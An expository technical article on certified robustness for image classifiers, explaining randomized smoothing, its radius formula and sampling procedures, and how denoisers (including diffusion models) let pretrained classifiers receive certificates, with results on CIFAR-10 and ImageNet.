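# Certified robustness from pretrained classifiers: denoising, fine-tuning and the use of prediction confidence

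## What a robustness certificate guarantees and how random noise provides it

Certified robustness is the study of classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the input within a stated distance can alter the label. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to obtain such a proof for large image classifiers. A program makes many thousands of copies of an image and adds random noise to each, a network labels every noisy copy, and the majority label becomes the prediction. At first the method needed a network trained on noisy images. Since 2020 researchers have also applied it to ordinary pretrained classifiers by putting a second model in front that removes the noise. These newer versions provide the same guarantee, and most of their strengths and failures follow from one short formula.

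### Adversarial examples, attacks and proofs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. If an image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker's change is a list δ of the same length, and the classifier receives x + δ. The usual measure of the size of δ is its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. An attacker with budget ε may use any δ whose l2 norm is at most ε. According to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy even at ε = 0.5, which is a very small change to a photograph.

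Most defences are heuristic. The most successful, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and adds them to the training set. It is hard to know whether such a defence works. Its designers run the attacks they know and report how many images are still classified correctly, which shows only that those attacks failed on those images. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

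Instead of testing a classifier with attacks, a certified defence proves that its prediction holds for every change to the input up to some size, including changes from attacks not yet invented. The certified radius of an input is the l2 distance within which the prediction provably does not change. It is a lower bound on the robust radius, the true distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, which may be much larger and is very hard to compute for a deep network (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020, *MACER*).

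A prediction can be constant and still wrong, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base a critique of certificates on this in *Position*. A classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate everywhere but be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class, so a certificate does not reveal whether an attack has taken place. They add that certificates can help an attacker who can read them, by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. Cullen and colleagues suspect that today's guarantees offer more "security theater" than security.

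A certificate for a received image still rules out some attacks, because distance is symmetric. If the image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker could not have moved it by as much as 0.5, then the original image lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same label, so the attack did not change the label. The certificate does not rule out a larger change, a different kind of change (such as a rotation, which can be large in l2 terms), or an ordinary mistake on the original. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification on similarly modest grounds, as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical use and as a way out of the cycle of defences and new attacks.

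### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from it, the smoothed classifier. For an input x, imagine every possible noisy copy x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added independently to each pixel value. Then g(x) is the label that f gives most often across those copies:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

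The noise level σ is a setting that the designer picks, and the fraction of copies that receive the winning label is the vote share p. Earlier groups had proved that g is robust, with loose bounds. The exact bound comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. In its commonest form it reads

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where R is the certified radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies: 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.90, 2.33 for 0.99.

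To prove the guarantee, suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies of x as "cat", with p above one half, and the attacker moves the image from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies is now centred on x + δ, and the prediction stays the same if f still labels more than half of the cloud "cat". Nothing is known about f except its share p at the old centre, so the proof must cover the worst case, which is the f with that share that labels the smallest share of the shifted cloud "cat".

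Cohen and colleagues identify it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart. The two clouds are Gaussians of the same shape, and the ratio of their densities at any point depends only on how far along the direction of δ the point lies. The worst f therefore spends its "cat" labels on the points that the shift makes rarest. It cuts space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the side away from the attacker's direction. For the "cat" side to hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After a shift of length ‖δ‖ the "cat" share falls to

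Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

and this exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is thus the distance from the image to the decision boundary in the worst case. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, an attacker who moves the image by 0.4 can push the vote share down to about 0.69 and no lower. At 0.64 the guarantee runs out.

A larger vote share gives a larger radius because a shift of a given length can change only a limited number of votes, so overturning a larger majority takes a longer shift. The relation is far from linear. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising the vote share p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

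The theorem holds for any base classifier f, including a network of any size or design. It is also tight, meaning that for any shift longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote share has a smoothed prediction that changes. But a particular network can be robust well beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where the prediction never changes, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

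The general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses the share p_B of the runner-up class. The short formula assumes the worst case, in which every vote against the winner went to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the short formula certifies nothing when p is at or below one half, although the general formula sometimes can. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the general formula gives a radius of 0.58σ and the short one gives none. Cohen and colleagues accepted this limitation because, in their experiments, the votes against the winner tended to go to one runner-up.

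### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, because that would require evaluating f on every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling, with separate procedures for using the classifier and for certifying it.

PREDICT returns only a label:

1. Draw n noisy copies of the image and have the base classifier label each one.
2. Count the votes and take the two labels with the most.
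3. Test whether the lead could be chance, by asking how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one between these two labels.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two labels, PREDICT answers at 67–33 and abstains at 66–34. It returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT at σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of test images with n = 100, 4% with n = 1,000 and 1% with n = 10,000. Most abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g would have misclassified. An attacker can still force an abstention, rather than a wrong answer, by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

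CERTIFY returns a label and a radius:

1. Draw a small number n₀ of noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most frequent label. These are the selection samples.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of n copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that label alone. These are the estimation samples.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p: a number that lies at or below the true vote share with probability at least 1 − α.
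4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh samples because a label chosen for being common in one set of draws will tend to be overrepresented in that set, so a confidence bound computed from the same draws would not be valid. A wrong guess in step 1 doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a label without a true majority will almost always fail the test in step 4. Cohen and colleagues compute the bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method for proportions.

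When σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, a classifier that labels about 90,300 of the copies "cat" gives a lower bound on p of 0.90 and a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A lower bound of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. With only 10,000 copies the bound is looser, and the classifier would have to label about 9,090 of them (90.9%) "cat" to reach the same 0.90.

Certifying is much slower than predicting. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds, while PREDICT took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples. A deployed system could therefore answer queries with PREDICT and use certification only to measure how robust it is.

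*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates for large networks, lists this as one of two basic weaknesses of smoothing. The other is that smoothing certificates are probabilistic. With α = 0.001, there is up to a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is invalid, which *LipNeXt* considers unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute. It also warns that a lower α would require many more samples. Smoothing does fall short of an absolute guarantee, but the need for more samples is a weaker objection, since Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α. With 100,000 samples, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

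### The ceiling on the radius and the zeros in the tables

In theory the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. In practice the number of samples caps it. Suppose all n votes agree. A true vote share of q would produce that outcome with probability qⁿ, so the data rule out only those values of q for which qⁿ is below α. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

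R_max = σ Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

With α = 0.001, this ceiling is about 3.2σ for 10,000 samples and 3.8σ for 100,000. More sampling raises it very little. A ceiling of 4σ requires roughly 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

The standard measure is certified accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Abstentions and wrong labels both count as failures. At radius 0, certified accuracy is the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, for networks trained on noisy images and certified with 100,000 samples. The ceilings in the table are calculated from the formula above.

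| Noise level σ | Ceiling on the radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros appear wherever the radius in the column exceeds the ceiling in the row. At σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero because no image could have been certified at that radius with that noise and that many samples, not because an attacker with budget 1.0 would succeed every time. More noise raises the ceiling but also hides more of the image, and clean accuracy drops from 83% to 47% as σ rises from 0.12 to 1.00.

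Sample counts differ between papers, and the difference matters most for radii near the largest that the sample count can certify. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used 100,000 samples on CIFAR-10 but 10,000 on ImageNet. At σ = 1 and 10,000 samples, an image reaches a certified radius of 3.0 only if at most three votes go to other labels.

Some papers summarize the curve of certified accuracy against radius with one number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as 0, and it equals the area under the curve. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR because it disproportionately rewards gains on easy images.

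### How large a change ε = 0.5 is

A change with l2 norm 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, is too small for a viewer to notice. A colour image of the usual ImageNet size, 224×224 pixels, has 150,528 values. The square root of that number is about 388, so the change alters each value by 0.5/388, or 0.0013 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale that displays and image files use for each colour, the root-mean-square change is about a third of one level. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same l2 norm amounts to about 2.3 levels.

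The certificate covers every change within the radius, however the attacker distributes it across pixels. At a radius of 1.0, according to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. At ε = 0.5, the attacker could change the same number of pixels by half as many levels.

The noise used for certification is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. At σ = 0.5, a typical pixel value moves by about 127 levels, and the noise over a whole ImageNet image has an l2 norm near 194, almost four hundred times the ε of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random change as drowning out the small deliberate one. They also show that higher resolution allows a larger certified radius. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ, and therefore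 twice the certified radius, at the same accuracy.

### Three quantities called confidence

Papers on this subject use the word "confidence" for at least three different numbers.

Class confidence is the probability that a network assigns to a class for one image. The softmax layer, the last step of most classifiers, produces it by turning raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Vote share is the fraction of noisy copies of the image that receive the winning label. Each copy counts as one vote for its highest-scoring class, regardless of the margin. Only vote share and σ determine the certified radius. The statistical confidence level, 1 − α, is the probability over the random draws of noise that the sampling procedure returns a valid certificate. It is usually 99.9% and does not measure whether the label is correct.

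Higher class confidence can come with a much smaller certified radius. Let σ = 0.5, with 100,000 estimation samples and α = 0.001. On every noisy copy of one photograph, a network gives "cat" a class confidence of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49. Every vote therefore goes to "cat", and the certified radius is 1.91, the maximum for these settings. On every noisy copy of another photograph, the network gives its top class a confidence of 0.99, but that class is "cat" on 60,000 copies and "dog" on 40,000. The lower bound on the vote share for "cat" is about 0.595, and the radius is 0.12, about one sixteenth of the first. Both certificates have a statistical confidence level of 99.9%.

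Class confidence and vote share often rise and fall together, so researchers use one as an easily computed stand-in for the other. The two are not always given separate names. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) use "confidence" for the probability that a classifier gives the correct class on a single image, and also for the proportion of an image's noisy copies that still show the right class after denoising, which is much closer to a vote share.

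### Why an ordinary classifier gets almost no certificate

The radius formula accepts any base classifier, but applying it to a good pretrained network without further changes would give valid certificates with nearly useless radii, because the network was trained on clean photographs rather than images with heavy Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues note that in high dimensions almost none of the noisy copies lie near the original image, so noisy and clean photographs form practically separate populations. A network that classifies clean photographs correctly may therefore misclassify noisy ones. The votes scatter across classes or concentrate on an irrelevant one, the correct label falls short of a majority, and CERTIFY either abstains or certifies the wrong class.

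*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by applying randomized smoothing directly to standard pretrained ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 4%, compared with 52% for the same architecture trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, it was 7% at ε = 0.25, compared with 59%. The smoothed version of the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network was only 10% accurate on clean images, no better than guessing among ten classes, although the unsmoothed network was as accurate on them as before. To certify such a network without training a new one for noise, the noise must be removed from each copy before the network labels it.

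## Training a denoiser for a fixed classifier

Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing in 2020 for people who want a certificate for a classifier that they cannot retrain, such as customers of a commercial image-recognition service. They put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier and applied randomized smoothing to the pair. On ImageNet, they certified 33% of test images at ε = 0.5. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% by using a pretrained diffusion model, a kind of image generator, as the denoiser. The construction has hardly changed since 2020, and its certificates are still valid for the same reason.

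### Why the certificate carries over

Write h for the pretrained classifier and D for the denoiser. The base classifier f of denoised smoothing is the two in sequence:

f(x + η) = h( D(x + η) ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I),

PREDICT and CERTIFY run on this f exactly as before, except that each vote now costs a pass through two networks.

The method needs no new proof, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser D followed by a classifier, even if D removes noise poorly. But the program must add the noise before it runs D, so that an attacker's change reaches D only together with the noise.

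The function f can include more than the denoiser and the classifier. The code that Microsoft released for the experiments on commercial services clips the noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, denoises the image, clips it again, saves it as a file and sends the file to the service. All of these steps are part of f, so the theorem covers them.

Because the denoiser affects the result only by changing the votes, a poor one can shrink the certified radius, make CERTIFY abstain or give the wrong label a majority, but it cannot invalidate the certificate.

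An attacker who knows both networks completely can search for a change that survives the cleaning of the input. Such a search can defeat a heuristic defence that relies only on cleaning, but with denoised smoothing it cannot succeed inside the certified radius, because the proof holds for every f with the observed vote share.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and h on its own remains as easy to fool as before. The guarantee also assumes that f stays the same. If a company replaces the model behind its service, certificates computed with the old model do not apply to the new one.

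### Restoring the pixels or restoring the label

Since any denoiser gives valid certificates, the remaining problem is to find one that wins many votes for the correct class. Salman and colleagues kept h fixed and trained D with two different losses. Mean squared error (MSE) measures how far the denoised image is from the clean one, pixel by pixel:

L_MSE = E ‖ D(x + η) − x ‖².

The average E runs over training images x and random noise η. The stability loss measures whether the classifier still gives the label that it gave to the clean image:

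L_stab = E [ −log H_h(x)( D(x + η) ) ].

Here h(x) is the classifier's label for the clean image, and H_h(x) is its class confidence in that label when given the denoised image. The stability loss is 0.11 at a class confidence of 0.9 and 2.30 at 0.1, so training pushes D towards outputs that the classifier labels the same way as the clean image. Neither loss uses the true labels. If the classifier mislabels a clean photograph, the stability loss trains the denoiser to preserve the mistake.

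The stability loss tends to certify more than mean squared error (MSE) because the certified radius depends on how often the classifier predicts the correct class under noise, which MSE improves only indirectly. MSE weights all pixels equally, whether they show sky or the beak that identifies the bird. It also favours blur, because many clean images could have produced the same very noisy one, and their average minimises the expected squared error. The classifier was trained on sharp photographs and may misclassify this average. The stability loss allows the denoised image to look odd as long as the classifier labels it correctly. Training the denoiser this way is close to training a single network on noisy images, with the classifier as its frozen second half.

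Training D with the stability loss requires the weights of h, because the training program has to send the error signal backwards through h to find out how D should change. A customer who can only submit images and read the answers can instead train D with MSE, which does not involve h, or apply the stability loss to substitute classifiers whose weights are available and hope that the denoiser also suits h. The code from Salman and colleagues includes a script that trains one denoiser against several substitutes, which should make it depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them. They also combined the losses, training with MSE first and then fine-tuning the denoiser with the stability loss.

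### How much the denoisers certified

The experiments used standard ResNets pretrained on clean images: a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers for ImageNet. Salman and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the classifier in the white-box setting and no knowledge of its design or weights in the black-box setting. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. An example in their code uses DnCNN, a small convolutional network, as the denoiser, trained with MSE at σ = 0.25. It attaches this denoiser to the ResNet-110 and certifies every twentieth CIFAR-10 test image, 500 in all.

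The table gives certified accuracy for the ResNet-110 and the ResNet-50. The last row for each dataset is for a network of the same design trained on noisy images, following Cohen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Method | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser, black-box | 45% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser, white-box | 56% | 41% | 19% | 13% |
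| CIFAR-10 | Trained on noise | 59% | 45% | 21% | 13% |
| ImageNet | No denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Denoiser, black-box | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| ImageNet | Denoiser, white-box | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ImageNet | Trained on noise | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |

Each entry in this table comes from the noise level that does best at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. In the white-box ImageNet results, the smoothed classifier that reaches 33% at ε = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 60%, and the one that reaches 14% at ε = 1.0 has a clean accuracy of 38%, according to figures collected by Carlini and colleagues.

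On CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser nearly matches training on noise. It is four points behind at ε = 0.5 and level at ε = 1.5. On ImageNet, it trails by 12 points at ε = 0.25, 19 at 0.5 and 25 at 1.0, and Salman and colleagues could not close this gap.

The same table shows that knowledge of the classifier raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20% to 41% at ε = 0.5, but added only two points on ImageNet. The weak part on ImageNet was therefore probably the denoiser itself, which had to reconstruct much larger and more varied images.

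### Commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues tested their method in the black-box setting on the image-labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon (AWS) and Clarifai, none of which lets customers see the model. They drew 100 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set, added noise to copies of each, denoised the copies, sent them to each service and counted the labels returned. They treated the service's own label for the clean photograph as the correct answer, so the experiment measured the label's stability but not its accuracy.

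The sample was kept small because customers pay for these queries. The example commands in *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the guide to this part of the code, use 20 selection samples and 100 estimation samples for each photograph, with σ = 0.12 and a denoiser trained with MSE. Certifying 100 photographs on one service therefore takes 12,000 queries. With the 100,000 estimation samples per photograph customary in research, it would have taken ten million queries. The program also saves every response, so users can recompute certificates without paying again.

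Certified radii are small with only 100 estimation samples. At α = 0.001, at least 66 votes must agree for CERTIFY to return a radius, and if all 100 agree the radius is 1.50σ. At σ = 0.12, no photograph can receive a certified radius above 0.18. On a 224×224 image, that is an average change of about an eighth of one brightness level out of 255. A photograph with 90 of 100 votes gets a radius of 0.09, while the same share of 100,000 votes would give 0.15. Certifying any photograph at ε = 0.5 with 100 votes would require a σ of at least 0.33, even with a unanimous vote.

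The voting rule adds another difficulty, because these services return a list of tags with scores and Microsoft's code takes the first tag as the vote. If noise moves "animal" above "dog", "dog" loses a vote although both tags are true. When a service returns no tags, the code records the label "None", so a photograph could in principle be certified as "None". The experiment shows that someone who can only query a model can still compute valid certificates for it, but the radii were too small and the queries too many for a practical defence.

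### A score function as the denoiser

If the denoiser was the weak part, a better one in front of the same classifier should improve certified robustness. Lee (2021) tried this in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, using a network from image generation that was a forerunner of diffusion models. The network estimates the score function, which gives the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy image more probable.

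The score leads to a denoiser in one line of algebra. Let y = x + η be a noisy image and p_σ(y) the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. For one particular clean image x, the density of y is a Gaussian around x, and the gradient of its logarithm is (x − y)/σ². Averaging over all the clean images that could have produced y gives

∇ log p_σ(y) = ( E[x | y] − y ) / σ²,

and therefore

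E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

The left-hand side is the average of the possible originals, which is the ideal output under MSE. So a network s that estimates the score gives the denoised image in one step, as y + σ² s(y; σ).

Lee's one-step denoiser and an MSE denoiser therefore have the same target image. But Salman and colleagues needed a new denoiser for every σ, whereas Lee trained a single network on 20 noise levels between 0.05 and 1.0, weighting the loss at each level by σ² so that no level dominated. Lee's training did not involve the classifier, so the same denoiser could be used with any classifier. Lee saw this as an advantage over the stability loss, which ties a denoiser to one network. A slower version with many small steps also handled Laplace and uniform noise, which give certificates for changes measured in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

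On ImageNet, with a standard pretrained ResNet-50 as the classifier, Lee certified 41% of images at ε = 0.5 and 24% at ε = 1.0, compared with 33% and 14% for the white-box denoiser of Salman and colleagues. This suggests that the earlier denoisers had limited the method, especially since Lee's denoiser had no access to the classifier. Training the classifier on noise still gave better results, at 52% and 39%. On CIFAR-10, Lee's denoiser brought almost no gain. It certified 42% of images against 41% at ε = 0.5 and the same 19% at ε = 1.0, but only 6% against 13% at ε = 1.5.

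Lee found that a network trained on many noise levels certified more than networks trained on a single level each. Carlini and colleagues later confirmed the effect in a cleaner experiment on CIFAR-10, using seven denoisers that differed only in their training noise. They added noise to test images, denoised them and measured how many a pretrained classifier labelled correctly. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 16.2% with a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25, 60.1% with one trained only at 0.5, 68.1% with one trained at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of noise that diffusion models use. The specialised denoisers of 2020 were therefore at a disadvantage even at the noise level they were trained on.

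Carlini and colleagues suggest that Lee's gains were small because the generative models of the time were not good enough. Lee had likewise named the difficulty of estimating the score for large images as the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. With a later diffusion model and a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 (95.2% clean accuracy before smoothing), they reached 55.7% certified accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with Lee's 42%. The comparison is not exact, since they also used a different classifier and ten times as many samples.

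The classifier accounts for some of the difference. Lee ran the same denoiser with four CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that those with higher clean accuracy also had higher certified accuracy. He attributed this to the denoiser not having been fitted to any one of them. The ImageNet comparison had used a ResNet-50, already an old design in 2021. Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that had 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy, so their 71% certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 reflects both a better classifier and a better denoiser.

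## Using a diffusion model as a one-step denoiser

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. To train one, researchers add Gaussian noise to real images, at strengths from barely visible to overwhelming, and adjust the network until it can remove the noise. Carlini and colleagues saw that such a network is already the denoiser that denoised smoothing requires, and that research groups had published good ones. They put one in front of a pretrained classifier and called the method diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS). It requires no further training, and joining the two models takes fewer than 15 lines of code. Later work still uses this method. For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way.

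### What the network learns

Most diffusion models work with pixel values from −1 to 1. For each training image x, the training program picks a timestep t at random and mixes the image with noise:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I).

A schedule fixes the number α_t in advance. It falls from almost 1 at the first timestep, where x_t is nearly the clean image, to almost 0 at the last, where x_t is nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. Solving the equation for x turns the noise estimate into an image estimate:

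x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂ ) / √α_t.

The error in x̂ is the error in ε̂ times a factor that depends only on t, so at any one timestep the best predictor of the noise is also the best predictor of the image in squared error. The best estimate of the image is the average of the possible originals, which was also the target of the MSE denoisers and of Lee's score network. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) had also derived this least-squares estimate for use with an already trained classifier. DDS therefore used the same kind of denoising, but with a much larger network that came much closer to this target.

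### Matching the noise level to a timestep

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image at full contrast, whereas a diffusion model expects an image whose contrast has shrunk by the factor √α. Multiplying the noisy copy x + η by √α fixes the contrast and leaves noise with standard deviation √α · σ. The model expects √(1 − α). The two agree when

σ² = (1 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(1 + σ²).

The σ in this equation must be on the model's own scale. The range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so converting an image to it doubles every difference between pixel values, including the noise. For σ = 0.5, DDS works as follows:

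1. Convert the image to the range from −1 to 1. The noise level becomes 1.0.
2. Compute α = 1/(1 + 1.0²) = 0.5 and look up the timestep t* at which the schedule reaches this value.
3. Add noise with standard deviation 1.0 to the image and multiply the result by √0.5, or 0.71. The noise now has standard deviation 0.71, which is what the model expects at t*.
4. Run the diffusion model once, with t* as the timestep, and compute x̂.
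5. Give x̂ to the classifier and count its label as one vote.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh noise, thousands of times, and compute the lower bound on the vote share and the certified radius as in CERTIFY. Divide the radius by 2 to return to the range from 0 to 1.

A lower bound of 0.90 gives a radius of 1.0 × 1.28 = 1.28 on the model's scale, which is 0.64 on the usual scale. This matches the radius the formula gives for σ = 0.5.

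Two mistakes are easy to make here. If a programmer forgets the conversion in step 2 and computes α from σ = 0.5, the result is 0.8. The model is then set to remove noise of 0.45, but its input contains noise of 0.89, so much of the noise remains. The smoothed classifier loses votes, but its certificates remain valid. Forgetting to halve the radius in step 6 is the dangerous mistake, because the program then reports a radius of 1.28 when it has proved only 0.64.

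The table gives the matching for the three usual noise levels. Its last column gives the position of t* among the timesteps, calculated for the cosine-shaped schedule that Carlini and colleagues use as their example.

| Noise level σ | On the model's scale | α | Contrast factor √α | Position of t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | about 30% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | about 50% |
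| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | about 70% |

A schedule has a finite number of timesteps, so an exact match may not exist. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the timestep whose α is closest. The small mismatch, like any flaw in the denoiser, does not invalidate the certificate.

### Certified accuracy without any training

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters that generates images without being given a class, and a transformer called BEiT-Large as the classifier. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The ceilings are calculated for that number of copies.

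| ImageNet, noise level σ | Ceiling on the radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model had 50 million parameters. The classifier was ViT-B/16, a transformer with 87 million parameters. Its makers had pretrained it on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on clean CIFAR-10 images, reaching 97.9% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results cover the whole test set, with 100,000 noisy copies per image.

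| CIFAR-10, noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.0% | 65.8% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 32.1% |
| 1.00 | 49.5% | 40.3% | 33.3% | 26.1% | 20.2% |

DDS certifies far more images than the earlier denoisers. At ε = 1.5 on ImageNet, it certifies 38.1%, compared with 11% for Lee and 6% for Salman and colleagues. At ε = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it certifies 32.1%, compared with 19% for both earlier methods.

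The best certified accuracies at different radii again come from different noise levels. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) object to reading them as one curve, because a user would have to know in advance which σ suits each image. Someone who wants the 29.5% certified accuracy at ε = 2.0 has to accept 60.0% clean accuracy, down from 88.6% before smoothing.

The ImageNet percentages are also imprecise. With 1,000 test images, chance alone can move a figure such as 71.1% by almost three points either way. Xiao and colleagues reran DDS with the same diffusion model and classifier and obtained 74.0% at ε = 0.5, 59.8% at 1.0, 47.0% at 1.5, 31.0% at 2.0 and 19.0% at 3.0. Their figure at ε = 1.5 is nine points higher than the original. A later method that beats the published DDS figures by a few points on ImageNet may therefore be no better than DDS, unless its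 designers ran both under the same conditions.

Certification is still slow because each noisy copy needs a pass through the diffusion model. On an A100 graphics card, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so certifying one test image takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level takes about two weeks on a single card. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that speed, 10,000 noisy copies take about eight minutes if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, or over four hours if it is the time for each copy.

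### Why one step is better than the full process

A diffusion model generates an image by working backwards through the timesteps. At each one, it estimates the finished image x̂, then mixes x̂ with the current noisy image and fresh Gaussian noise to form the slightly less noisy image for the next step. DDS computes the first x̂ and skips the mixing and all later steps.

That first estimate is an average over possible originals, so it looks blurred. The full process instead returns one sharp image. Xiao and colleagues prove that an ideal reverse process, starting from a noisy image y (before the contrast change), returns a given image x with a probability density proportional to

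p(x) · exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ).

The first factor is how common images like x are, and the second is how well x fits the noisy image. The process therefore draws at random from the plausible originals. This randomness is useful in a generator, which should produce varied images, but it wastes votes in a classifier.

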